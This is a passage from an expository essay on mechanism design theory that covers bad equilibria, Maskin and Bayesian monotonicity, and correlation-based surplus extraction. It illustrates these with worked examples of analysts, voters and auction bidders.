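# How noisy signals about other agents' types can remove bad equilibria in mechanism design

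## Why a well-designed mechanism can still have bad equilibria

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer, called the planner, does not. A town council considering a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each resident, and a seller does not know what each bidder would pay. Both have to ask, and anyone who cares about the result may have a reason to distort the answer. Leonid Hurwicz opened the field in 1960 by treating a mechanism as a message system, in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Implementation in Bayesian equilibrium* (Palfrey, 1992) describes a planner who starts out knowing fairly little and has to collect the relevant facts from around the economy before acting on them.

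Under a well-designed mechanism, people do best by being honest if they expect everyone else to be honest. But the same mechanism may also have an equilibrium in which people lie because they expect the others to lie, and its rules don't determine which equilibrium they end up in. Economists have looked for ways to remove the dishonest equilibria since Eric Maskin's work in 1977. One newer approach is to give a participant a little extra information, which may be wrong, about what the others privately know.

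### Two analysts and a board

*Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A firm's board must decide whether to invest more in a product, keep things as they are, or leave the market. The right choice depends on demand, which the board cannot observe. A senior and a junior analyst have each privately seen a sign that demand is high (H) or low (L).

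The board is the planner and the analysts are the agents. An agent's type is what she knows privately, which in other settings might be her taste for a public park or her valuation of a painting. A type profile is a list of everyone's types. The four profiles here are HH, HL, LH and LL, with the senior analyst's type first. The board and the analysts start from the same beliefs about how likely each profile is, called the common prior. Yan puts probability 1/3 on HH, 1/3 on LL, and 1/6 on each of HL and LH.

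An analyst who has seen her own sign can use Bayes' rule to update the prior, discarding the profiles that her observation excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the senior analyst sees H, the remaining profiles are HH and HL, which together had probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The probability that her colleague also saw H is therefore (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. The same calculation applies if she sees L, and to the junior analyst, so each analyst always thinks the other is twice as likely to have the same type as a different one.

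If the board knew the analysts' types, it would invest at HH, keep the status quo at HL, and leave the market whenever the senior analyst has seen L. It would also pay each analyst 1 when their types match and 0 when they differ. A rule like this, which assigns one wanted outcome to each type profile, is a social choice function. Since the board doesn't know the types, it uses the direct mechanism, in which it asks each analyst for her type and applies the rule as though the answers were true. The analysts care only about money, so for them this is a game that pays each of them 1 if their reports agree and 0 otherwise. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies this payment rule under its usual name, output agreement. It is one of a family of schemes for getting honest answers when no one has a correct answer to check them against, as with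 grades for essays.

A strategy fixes what an agent will report for each type she might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium every agent's strategy is the best she can do on average, given her type, the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives her, and the strategies of the others. A social choice function is incentive compatible if honesty is such an equilibrium of the direct mechanism. Write F for the function, θᵢ for agent i's true type, θ₋ᵢ for the types of the others and uᵢ for her payoff. The condition is then

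E[uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ]

for every true type θᵢ and every false one θᵢ′ she might claim. The board's function passes. If the junior analyst is honest, a senior analyst who has seen H expects 2/3 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L.

### What the revelation principle leaves open

A planner could use far more elaborate rules than asking people for their types, but since the 1970s economists have mostly not had to search through them. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background to that year's economics prize for Hurwicz, Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives the short argument why. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, an agent of type t sends some message m(t). The planner can build a direct mechanism that treats a report of t as the old mechanism treated m(t). If an agent could gain by claiming to be type t′ in the new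 mechanism, she could have gained by sending m(t′) in the old one, which is impossible because the old mechanism was in equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcomes as before.

This is the revelation principle. It implies that a planner can partially implement her social choice function exactly when the function is incentive compatible. Partial implementation requires only that some equilibrium of some mechanism give the wanted outcomes.

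The argument follows a single equilibrium from the old mechanism to the new one, but the new one may have others. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, call this a "serious caveat". Incentive compatibility guarantees only that an agent cannot gain by lying when everyone else is honest. In one of their examples, two agents divide two goods. The first agent has two equally likely types, one of which is indifferent between the divisions that result from the two reports, so that type may claim to be the other. If it does, the goods are divided inefficiently half the time, and the second agent cannot respond because he has only one type and therefore nothing to report.

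Full implementation, the stricter standard, requires that the mechanism have an equilibrium and that every equilibrium give the desired outcomes. Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, splits the task into incentive compatibility, which ensures a good equilibrium exists, and uniqueness, which rules out equilibria with any other outcome.

How much a planner loses by ignoring uniqueness depends on how she weighs a mechanism's equilibria. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that she can replace any mechanism with an honest direct one, in every environment and without being worse off, only if she judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. If she gives any weight to worse equilibria, the replacement will leave her worse off in some environment. Whitmeyer's proof starts from a game between two agents who each want to use the same reporting rule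 as the other. Both being honest is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. The agents earn the same in either case, but the planner is worse off when they lie.

### Four equilibria

An analyst with two possible types and two possible reports has four pure (non-random) strategies. She can tell the truth, always report high, always report low, or always lie by reporting the opposite of what she sees.

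Suppose the junior analyst always lies. A senior analyst who has seen H still thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he has seen H too, in which case he will report L, so she reports L. If she has seen L, she reports H for the same reason, so her best reply to lying is to lie. If he always reports high, she gets 1 for certain by reporting high and 0 by reporting low, whatever she has seen. The same reasoning applies if he always reports low, and the earlier calculation showed that the best reply to honesty is honesty. Each strategy is therefore the unique best reply to itself, so exactly four of the sixteen possible pairings are equilibria.

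| Both analysts | Expected pay of each | Firm's action at HH, HL, LH, LL | Chance of the action the board wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 2/3 | invest, status quo, exit, exit | 1 |
| Always report high | 1 | invest, invest, invest, invest | 1/3 |
| Always report low | 1 | exit, exit, exit, exit | 1/2 |
| Always lie | 2/3 | exit, exit, status quo, invest | 0 |

(There are equilibria with randomising as well. If each analyst tosses a fair coin and reports the result, neither can do better than 1/2.)

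The last three rows are bad equilibria, meaning equilibria whose outcomes differ from the social choice function. Under always-lie, the firm takes the wrong action at every profile, and it invests exactly when both analysts have seen low demand.

A deception is a rule for which type an agent reports given her true type, and a group deception consists of one such rule per agent. The analysts' bad equilibria include two sorts. Always-high and always-low are pooling deceptions, in which an agent sends the same report whatever her type, so the report carries no information. Always-lie is a relabelling deception, in which the agents swap the names of their types, so their reports are as informative as honest ones to anybody who knows about the swap. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) draw the same distinction in *Carrot and Stick* between what they call uninformed and permutation strategies.

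The analysts can't be expected to settle on honesty for its pay, since it pays 2/3 while the pooling equilibria pay 1 for certain. The pooling equilibria's advantage doesn't depend on Yan's particular numbers, because two people who always give the same answer always match. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, find that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in a more refined family of payment rules either.

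Agents may also drift into pooling without planning to collude. Frongillo and colleagues replace the two possible observations with a number on a continuous scale, the sum of a component common to all agents and a private error, both normally distributed around zero. Suppose the planner announces that anything above 0.1 counts as high. An agent who observes 0.11 thinks there is only a 48 per cent chance that her peer is above 0.1, so she does better to report low. Once agents like her report low, the effective cut-off rises to, say, 0.13, and the same reasoning applies to agents just above that. The cut-off keeps rising until everyone reports low. Only a cut-off of exactly 0 stays in place, and any small move away from it starts the drift. This argument relies on the fairly natural assumption that agents near the cut-off switch first and a few at a time.

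The analysts earn the same under always-lie as under honesty, because two liars agree whenever two honest analysts would. In this example, no payment rule based only on the two reports can make honesty an equilibrium without making always-lie one too. Suppose the board pays the senior analyst any amount t(r₁, r₂) for the reports r₁ and r₂. If both analysts are honest, a senior analyst who has seen H and reports H expects (2/3)·t(H,H) + (1/3)·t(H,L). If both lie, a senior analyst who has seen *L* and reports H expects the same sum, because her colleague has also seen L with probability 2/3 and will then report H. The same match holds for every type and every report, and for the junior analyst too.

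The board could not detect the lie from its records either. Swapping H and L leaves Yan's prior unchanged, so honest and lying analysts produce the same mix of reports over time. With a lopsided prior, say 1/2 on HH, 1/4 on LL and 1/8 on each mixed profile, honest analysts would report high 5/8 of the time and liars 3/8, so a board that knew the prior would have some evidence of lying. Kong and colleagues assume a lopsided prior for this reason. They then choose payments under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium. That may steer people towards the truth, but it does not remove the other equilibria, as full implementation requires. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that a planner who does not know the prior can never pay honesty strictly more than a relabelling.

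### Telling someone more

The remaining option is to change what the agents know. An analyst's own type already gives her some information about her colleague's, since seeing H raises the probability that he saw H from 1/2 to 2/3. A signal about other agents' types adds information of this kind. It is a random message whose probabilities depend on the others' types, and the recipient uses it to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Yan considers full-support signals, which can change the probabilities of type profiles but never rule any out.

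Most of the recent work on information in mechanisms that Yan reviews concerns signals about an agent's own payoff rather than about other agents' types. For example, inspecting a house before an auction may change how much a bidder values it, whereas hearing that a rival is keen changes only her forecast of the rival's bid. The two kinds of signal can overlap when one person's information bears on another's valuation. Yan rules this out by assuming private values, so that each agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and her own type.

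Information about others can do harm. Suppose the senior analyst receives a note that names her colleague's type and is right three times in four. She has seen H, but the note names L. The weight on his having seen H is now 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and the weight on L is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, so the chance that he saw H is only 2/5. If he is honest, he will probably report L, so she reports L too, and honesty, which the board wanted, is no longer an equilibrium. Any note with an accuracy above 2/3 has this effect. Always-lie stops being an equilibrium for the same reason. Always-high and always-low, the two equilibria that pay the analysts best, remain because an analyst can't earn more by knowing the type of a colleague who reports the same thing regardless.

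So a signal would have to go to someone whose own honesty does not depend on her guesses about the others, and she would need a way to act on it. Work between 1977 and 1991 produced rules that let an agent object to false reports. Yan's full version of the example, from 2024 and 2025, adds a chief executive and uses a noisy signal to remove a bad equilibrium. Whether telling her more about the analysts does so without losing the good equilibrium depends largely on who else learns what she is told.

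## 1977 to 1991: rules that let an agent object to false reports

In a direct mechanism an agent can report only her own type, so she cannot tell the planner if she realises that the others are lying. In 1977 Maskin proposed letting her reject the others' reports and propose a different outcome. The planner grants the proposal only if she would not have wanted it had the reports been true, so nobody gains by objecting to true reports. Removing the bad equilibria then depends on whether, for every lie that matters, some agent would gain from a proposal that meets this condition.

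### When everyone knows every type

Maskin assumed complete information, meaning that every agent knows the whole type profile and only the planner does not. The planner can then ask each agent about everyone, and with three or more agents an honest equilibrium costs her nothing. Palfrey shows this with what he calls an agreement mechanism. Each agent reports a complete profile. If all of them, or all but one, report the same profile, the planner applies the social choice function to it, and otherwise she imposes some fixed outcome. When the others report the truth, a lone false report changes nothing, so no agent gains by making one. Every social choice function passes, however unwelcome its outcomes. (Two agents are harder, because the planner can't tell which of two conflicting reports is false. She then needs an outcome bad enough to deter both.)

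A lone dissenter is as powerless when the others agree on a lie as when they report truthfully, so every unanimous report, true or false, is an equilibrium of the agreement mechanism.

Maskin found the property that a social choice function must have if a planner is to get rid of such equilibria. Take an agent i, an outcome a and a type profile θ. Her lower contour set is the set of outcomes she likes no better than a at θ:

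Lᵢ(a, θ) = {b : uᵢ(a, θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θᵢ)}

A social choice function F is Maskin monotonic if, whenever F(θ) = a and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, F(θ′) = a. In other words, if the planner wants a when the types are θ, and no outcome rises above a in any agent's ranking when the types change to θ′, she must still want a.

To see why full implementation requires this, suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and F(θ) = a. Then the mechanism has an equilibrium at θ, a list of messages m, that gives a. Every outcome agent i could reach by changing only her own message lies in Lᵢ(a, θ), since otherwise she would change it. If Lᵢ(a, θ′) contains Lᵢ(a, θ), she doesn't prefer any of those outcomes to a at θ′ either. If this holds for every agent, m is also an equilibrium at θ′, so a must be the outcome the planner wants there.

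Palfrey illustrates a failure with the judgment of Solomon. Two women, Alpha and Beta, know whose baby it is, but the king does not. He can give the baby to either woman, cut it in half, or execute all three.

| | Alpha's ranking, best first | Beta's ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is the mother | Alpha gets it, Beta gets it, divide, execute | Beta gets it, divide, Alpha gets it, execute |
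| Beta is the mother | Alpha gets it, divide, Beta gets it, execute | Beta gets it, Alpha gets it, divide, execute |

Alpha ranks the outcome "Alpha gets it" first in both rows. Beta ranks it above only execution in the top row, and above division as well in the bottom row. Since it doesn't fall in either woman's ranking from the top row to the bottom, monotonicity would require Solomon to give Alpha the baby even when it is Beta's. So no mechanism can fully implement what he wants in Nash equilibrium. If both women falsely say that Alpha is the mother, Beta can object only by proposing an outcome that she would like no better than Alpha's getting the baby if the claim were true, but that she in fact prefers. The only candidate is execution, which she likes less.

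Monotonicity is hard to satisfy in voting. According to Maskin and Sjöström's survey *Implementation Theory* (2002), if voters may rank three or more candidates in any strict order and each candidate wins in some case, the only monotonic social choice function is a dictatorship. Monotonicity is easier to satisfy in markets, where the outcomes of competitive trading satisfy it after a slight modification.

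### Maskin's three rules

Maskin's mechanism asks each of n agents for an outcome, a type profile and a whole number from 1 to n.

Rule 1: if everyone names the same profile θ and the outcome a = F(θ), the outcome is a.

Rule 2 applies if everyone except agent j does so. Agent j then gets the outcome b she has named if b is in Lⱼ(a, θ). If it is not, the outcome is still a.

Rule 3 covers every other case. The planner adds up the numbers, divides the sum by n, and uses the remainder to select the agent whose named outcome takes effect.

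Maskin and Sjöström describe rule 2 as a right to object. Suppose the agents all name θ when the true profile is θ*, and the planner does not want outcome a at θ*. By monotonicity, there is an outcome b that some agent likes no better than a at θ but prefers to a at θ*. She can get b by naming it under rule 2, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium. If the consensus is true, no agent can use rule 2 to get an outcome she prefers to a, so honest reporting remains an equilibrium.

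Rule 3 deals with equilibria in which the agents disagree. Once one agent dissents, any of the others can trigger rule 3 and, given everybody else's numbers, choose her own so that the remainder selects her. In an equilibrium with disagreement, all agents but at most one must therefore already have their favourite outcome. Maskin adds a condition called no veto power, under which the planner wants any outcome that at least n − 1 agents rank first, so the planner also wants the outcomes of these equilibria. When there are goods to divide, the condition usually holds trivially, because no two people have the same favourite division.

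With three or more agents, monotonicity and no veto power together suffice for full implementation. The 1977 paper did not contain a complete proof, but Steven Williams, Rafael Repullo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo supplied rigorous proofs between 1986 and 1988.

### When types are private

Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986), in *Implementation in differential information economies*, took the first step away from complete information. They studied nonexclusive information, in which the other agents together know whatever any one agent knows. Suppose there are three facts and each of three agents knows a different pair of them, so any two agents together know all three. If one agent lies, her report contradicts another agent's. The planner may not be able to tell who lied, but she can tell that someone did and give everybody nothing. That deters a lone liar, so the planner still doesn't need a separate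 incentive compatibility condition.

In Yan's setting, at the opposite extreme, every type profile has positive probability, so the other agents' reports can never contradict an agent's own. This remains true with a full-support signal, which rules out no profile. Any such signal that removes a bad equilibrium must therefore do so by changing the probabilities of type profiles rather than by showing that a report is impossible.

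An objection can still work when no agent knows the others' types for certain. Palfrey gives an example from Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson in which two agents are each independently red or blue with equal probability. There are three outcomes, a, b and c. A red first agent values them at 2, 1 and 0, and a blue one at 0, 4 and 9. The planner wants b if the second agent is blue, and the first agent's favourite outcome if the second agent is red. Honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but so is a pooling deception in which both agents always report blue, which always produces b.

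The planner can remove the bad equilibrium by letting the first agent add "truth" or "lie" to her report. If she says "lie", the planner reverses the second agent's report. If the second agent always reports blue, she says "lie", reports her own type, and gets her favourite outcome every time. He would then do better to report red, and Palfrey finds that no equilibrium with unwanted outcomes is left. If he is honest, she gains nothing by saying "lie". His two types are equally likely, so a red first agent expects 1.5 and a blue one 6.5, whichever word she sends.

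### Bayesian monotonicity

The general condition has the same two parts, a proposal that does not pay under honesty and does pay under the lie. Write α for a group deception, so that αᵢ(θᵢ) is what agent i reports when her type is θᵢ, and α₋ᵢ for the deceptions of everyone else. F satisfies Bayesian monotonicity if, for every α that changes the outcome at some profile, there are an agent i and an alternative rule y, which assigns an outcome to each combination of reports by the other agents, such that

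E[uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(y(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) | θᵢ] for every type θᵢ, and

E[uᵢ(F(α(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)), θᵢ′) | θᵢ′] < E[uᵢ(y(α₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θᵢ′) | θᵢ′] for some type θᵢ′.

The inequality with ≥ is the honesty test. It must hold for every type the objector could have, because the planner does not know her type. The strict inequality means that at least one of her types gains from y when the others are following the deception. An agent with such a y can undermine the deception. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) gives this version, which is equivalent to Jackson's.

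The two analysts' always-lie equilibrium fails the condition, because any y that pays under the lie would pay just as well under honesty.

To see why full implementation requires Bayesian monotonicity, suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and let σ be an equilibrium that gives F. Take a deception α that changes the outcome, and suppose each agent i of type θᵢ sends the message that σ prescribes for type αᵢ(θᵢ). The outcomes are now F(α(θ)), which differs from F(θ) at some profile θ, so this behaviour cannot be an equilibrium. Some type θᵢ′ of some agent i must therefore gain by sending a different message m′. Let y(θ₋ᵢ) be the outcome when agent i sends m′ and the others send what σ prescribes for θ₋ᵢ. The strict inequality holds because θᵢ′ gains from m′ when the others follow the deception. The honesty test holds because every type of agent i could have sent m′ in the honest equilibrium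 σ, and none would have gained by it.

Sufficient conditions for full implementation came later. In *Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies*, Palfrey and Srivastava (1989) proved that with three or more agents, Bayesian monotonicity and a condition slightly stronger than incentive compatibility are together sufficient. In *Bayesian Implementation*, Jackson (1991) proved that a planner in an economic environment with three or more agents can achieve full implementation if and only if incentive compatibility, Bayesian monotonicity and a condition called closure all hold. Closure matters only when the planner would accept any of several social choice functions, because a single function satisfies it automatically.

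An environment is economic if, for every social choice function and every profile, at least two agents would prefer some other outcome. Any economy with at least three agents and a divisible good that everyone wants more of is economic. Jackson also has a theorem for other environments, which requires a condition that combines Bayesian monotonicity with no veto power. Duggan's *Bayesian Implementation* (1995) extended Jackson's results to agents with infinitely many possible types.

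### Jackson's mechanism

Jackson's mechanism has the same basic structure as Maskin's. When the planner has a single social choice function F, each agent reports her type and names a rule that she would impose if free to choose. She may also file an objection, which is an alternative rule y, and she may submit a list of numbers for a contest.

If nobody objects and at most one agent submits numbers, the planner applies F to the reported types.

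If exactly one agent objects and the others submit no numbers, the planner runs the honesty test on the objector's proposal, y. The proposal passes if every type the objector might have would expect at least as much from F as from y when the others are honest. If it passes, the planner applies y to the reports. Otherwise, she ignores the objection and applies F.

In all remaining cases the contest decides, and the winner's own rule takes effect.

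The contest is a guessing game. Let S be the largest number of types that any agent has. Each contestant secretly sets a whole number from 0 to S² for each rival, and makes S guesses at the number each rival has set for her. Whoever guesses right about the most rivals wins. An agent who knows the others' strategies, but not their types, can be sure of winning. Each rival sets at most one number for each of his types, so her S guesses can cover them all. Across all his types, he makes at most S² different guesses at her number, so she can choose one of the S² + 1 possible numbers that he never guesses.

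Honest reporting without objections is an equilibrium, because incentive compatibility makes a false type unprofitable and the honesty test makes an objection unprofitable. No equilibrium can involve a lone objector or a contest. In either case, every agent except at most one could submit a winning number and impose the rule they like best. In an economic environment at least two agents are not getting what they want most, so at least one of them would gain by doing so. In every equilibrium, therefore, all agents send a type and nothing else that affects the outcome. If those types amount to a deception that changes the outcome, Bayesian monotonicity implies that some agent gains by objecting.

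### The test depends on what the objector believes

Under complete information, the planner can check an objection by looking at the objector's ranking of two outcomes. Under incomplete information, she has to compare two averages weighted by the objector's beliefs about the other agents' types, so she must know those beliefs. If they change, an objection that used to fail the test may pass, or the reverse, even if nobody's preferences have changed. This is how information about others affects full implementation.

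In the example with red and blue types, let p be the probability that the second agent is red. If he is honest, a red first agent expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from saying "truth" and 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p from saying "lie". These are equal at p = 1/2. At p = 0.4, she expects 1.4 from "truth" and 1.6 from "lie", so she would call an honest colleague a liar, and the extra word would destroy the equilibrium the planner wanted to keep.

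The planner could offer her a harsher alternative, which gives outcome a if he reports blue and c, her worst outcome, if he reports red. At p = 0.4, this is worth only 1.2 to her red type under honest reporting, so it passes the test for that type. It also passes for her blue type. Once p falls below 1/3, this alternative fails the test too. To be worth proposing, an alternative must give the objector her favourite outcome when he reports blue, and if his type is usually blue, she would want that alternative whether or not he was lying.

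In a starker example from Palfrey and Srivastava, a planner can implement the same social choice function under one information structure but not under another. Three agents choose between two outcomes, a and b, by majority. Each prefers b with probability q, independently of the others. Under complete information, majority rule meets both of Maskin's conditions. If a wins and no agent's preference then changes from a to b, a still wins, and any outcome that two of the three agents rank first wins. Maskin's mechanism therefore fully implements majority rule.

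Now suppose each agent knows only her own preference, and consider the deception in which everyone always reports b. Only an agent who prefers a would object, and her alternative must give a when both of the others report b, because under the deception they always do. If the others were honest, both would report b with probability q², so the alternative would give her a with at least that probability. Majority rule gives her a unless both of the others prefer b, so she gets a with probability 1 − q². Her objection passes the test only if 1 − q² ≥ q². If q² exceeds 1/2, the objection fails and no mechanism can fully implement majority rule.

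At q = 0.8, for instance, she would expect at least 0.64 from her alternative and 0.36 from majority rule. At q = 0.6, she can propose a when both other agents report b, and b otherwise. She would expect 0.36 from this proposal and 0.64 from majority rule. An agent who prefers b would expect 0.64 from the proposal and 0.84 from majority rule. The test therefore holds for both types, and she can undermine this deception.

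Both thresholds, 1/3 for p and 1/2 for q², assume that the planner cannot use lotteries. If she can, an objection can give the objector only a small chance of the outcome she wants, so she has less reason to object when the others are honest. In the majority example with q = 0.8, suppose the alternative selects a if both others report a, selects a with 10 per cent probability if both report b, and selects b otherwise. If the others are honest, an agent who prefers a expects 0.04 + 0.064 = 0.104 from this alternative, compared with 0.36 under majority rule. An agent who prefers b also does worse than under majority rule. Under the deception, the alternative gives the objector a 10 per cent chance of a, while majority rule gives her none. Maskin and Sjöström cite a more general 1993 result by Hitoshi Matsushima, that Bayesian monotonicity is a very weak condition when lotteries are available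 and agents' payoffs are additive in money.

Without that help, some familiar goals run into the same difficulty as majority rule. *On Bayesian Implementable Allocations* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1986) shows that in economies where agents are incompletely informed, a planner cannot fully implement the set of efficient allocations or the core (the allocations that no group of traders could improve on by trading among themselves). She can implement both under complete information.

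### Ruling out foolish strategies instead

In the always-b equilibrium, an agent who prefers a would never do worse by reporting a, and would sometimes do better, so reporting b is a weakly dominated strategy. Palfrey and Srivastava assume that people don't play such strategies. They consider three or more agents with private values. No agent is indifferent between all outcomes, each has a best and a worst outcome, and any two types of the same agent rank some pair of outcomes differently. They prove that a planner can then make any incentive-compatible social choice function the only equilibrium outcome. The result doesn't require Bayesian monotonicity, which removes most of the reason to care what agents know about each other.

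The assumption about types excludes agents whose types differ only in what they believe about others. The two analysts are such agents, since each wants only money whichever type they are. Palfrey suggests that financial traders may be another case.

The mechanism behind the theorem is also peculiar. Each message includes a number for breaking ties. Whatever positive number an agent names, she would do at least as well, and sometimes better, by naming the number halfway between it and the next whole number. The same is true of that new number, and of every one after it. Palfrey and Srivastava conclude that nobody will name a positive number.

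### Are the contests artificial?

Jackson objected to constructions of this kind in 1992. If every option in some part of a game is worse than another option there, and so on without end, the theory predicts that people will avoid that part, but only because they have no sensible way to play it. The simplest version of the tie-breaking contest, in which whoever names the highest whole number gets everything, has the same problem. Since there is no highest whole number, nobody has a best reply and there is no equilibrium. A real group that ended up in the contest would still do something, but the theory doesn't predict what.

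Jackson asked what a planner could achieve with bounded mechanisms, in which any dominated strategy is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. Palfrey reports that these mechanisms can implement almost no social choice function if the planner assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. The restriction is much less severe if she also assumes that they play an equilibrium. Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava found in 1994 that, with both assumptions and complete information, bounded mechanisms can implement everything that is implementable in Nash equilibrium.

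Finite contests, such as Maskin's remainders and Jackson's guessing game, avoid the endless escalation. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen proved that finite mechanisms are enough in a broad class of cases with incomplete information. But they also found a social choice function, with just two agents, two outcomes and two types per agent, that a planner can implement only with infinitely many messages.

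Finite contests also tend to create equilibria in which agents randomise, as people do in rock-paper-scissors, and the theorems of 1977 to 1991 covered only pure strategies. Jackson was the first to take this problem seriously, in a 1992 paper. He gave an example that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, but for which every finite mechanism introduces unwanted equilibria with randomising agents. Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra showed in 2010 that a planner can rule out these bad equilibria as well if a stronger form of Bayesian monotonicity holds, again in economic environments with three or more agents.

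Dilip Abreu and Matsushima proposed another solution in 1992, for planners who will accept the wanted outcome with probability close to one. In their mechanism for complete information, each agent reports her own preferences once and then reports the whole profile many times. Each repetition determines a small share of the outcome. The first agent to depart from the original reports receives a small penalty that still exceeds what she could gain on one repetition. Repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves only honest reporting, so the mechanism needs no contest and has no random equilibria. Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal replied that people may well not behave as equilibrium predicts in games of this kind, and Palfrey mentions early experiments in which the mechanism performed poorly in some settings.

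Maskin and Sjöström think the complaint about artificiality is somewhat misplaced. The theorems are meant to show which social choice functions can be implemented at all, and a mechanism that has to work for all of them is bound to be complicated. A planner who wants to implement one particular function can often find a simpler mechanism, such as the one that uses the single word "lie".

They raise another difficulty that would remain even then. When an agent objects, the planner learns that the true profile is one at which the objector prefers her own proposal. Given that knowledge, the planner may not want the proposal either, and she would be tempted to abandon the rules and choose again. If the agents expect her to do so, the right to object loses its force, and the false consensus may survive.

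## 1984 to 1998: using the correlation between agents' types

Because the analysts' types are correlated, an analyst who has seen H believes her colleague has also seen H with probability 2/3, while one who has seen L puts that probability at 1/3. The two types therefore value a bet on the colleague's report differently. A planner who knows the prior can design a bet that breaks even on average for one type and loses money for the other, and attach it to the first type's report.

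Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied what a seller can gain from bidders who know something about each other that he does not. Suppose two collectors want a painting that is worth either 10 or 4 to each of them, and their types, high and low, have the same prior as the analysts' types. The seller would like to sell to whoever values the painting more, at that valuation, and to toss a coin if they tie. If he asks for valuations and charges the winner what she reports, an honest bidder gains nothing. A high bidder who claims to be low faces a low rival one time in three, wins half of those ties, and gains 6 when she wins, so her expected gain from lying is 1/3 × 1/2 × 6 = 1.

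The seller can cancel that gain with a side payment that depends on both reports.

| Bidder's own report | Rival reports high | Rival reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | receives 2 | pays 4 |
| Low | pays 4 | receives 2 |

If her rival is honest, a high bidder who reports high expects 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 4 = 0 from the side payment. If she reports low, she expects 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 4 = −2, which outweighs the 1 she would expect to gain in the sale. A low bidder who claims to be high also loses 2 on average from the side payment, and she may have to pay 10 for a painting worth 4 to her. Each bidder therefore does best to report honestly if the other does. The side payments cost the seller nothing on average, and he collects 10 if either bidder is high and 4 otherwise. His expected revenue is 8, the full expected value of the painting to its buyer. In an ordinary second-price auction, where the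 winner pays the loser's bid, he would expect 6.

The same argument applies outside auctions, because large enough side payments outweigh whatever an agent might gain by influencing the decision. D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2003) note in *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* that all a planner who uses such payments needs to know about preferences is an upper limit on what anyone would pay to change the decision.

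### How much correlation the planner needs

The prior for two agents can be written as a table of probabilities, with a row for each type of one agent and a column for each type of the other. The full-rank condition says that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows, and no column is a weighted sum of the other columns, where weights may be negative. The analysts' rows, (1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/3), satisfy the condition because neither is a multiple of the other. If types were independent, every row would be a multiple of every other, so all types of an agent would hold the same beliefs about the other agent's type and put the same value on any bet about it.

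Full rank lets the seller take the whole surplus even when he wants honesty to be best whatever the rival does. He runs a second-price auction, which already has that property, and charges each bidder a fee f that depends only on her rival's report. Her own report can't change the fee, so it doesn't affect her honesty. A high bidder expects to gain 1/3 × 6 = 2 in the auction and a low bidder 0, so the seller needs

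(2/3)·f(H) + (1/3)·f(L) = 2 and (1/3)·f(H) + (2/3)·f(L) = 0.

The solution is f(H) = 4 and f(L) = −2. Full rank guarantees that equations of this kind have a solution for any gains on the right-hand side.

A weaker condition is enough if truthful reporting only has to be each agent's best reply when the others report truthfully. *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov 2004) states the condition that no type's beliefs may equal a weighted average of the beliefs of the same agent's other types. To see why, suppose a bidder has three possible types, which assign probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 to the rival being a high type. The seller wants to attach a bet to the middle type's report, and the bet should break even on average for the middle type but lose money for the other two. No such bet exists, because the middle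 type's beliefs are the average of the other two types' beliefs, so the middle type also expects to lose money on any bet that both of them expect to lose money on.

Correlated types can easily fail both conditions. Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, point out that if agents' types are independent once the state of the world is known, the table's rank cannot exceed the number of states. For example, suppose demand is either high or low, and analysts grade it from 1 to 10 with independent errors. The rank is then at most 2, and the beliefs of analysts who give middle grades lie between the beliefs of those who give extreme ones.

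Full extraction also fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, according to a proof by Robert that Amarante (2003) cites in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*. This matters in the example, where the high bidder has to risk losing 4. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that economists' common claim that nearly all priors permit full extraction depends on considering a family of priors that is not convex, so that a mixture of two priors in the family may lie outside it.

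### The bidders can agree on a lie

The side payments reward matching reports, as the board's payments to its analysts do, and they leave the same kind of bad equilibrium, in which every collector always reports low. If the others do this, a high bidder who reports low wins the painting half the time at a price of 4, for an average gain of 3, and receives the side payment of 2. If she reported high instead, she would pay 10 for a painting worth 10 and lose 4 in side payments. A low bidder gets 2 by reporting low and loses 10 by reporting high.

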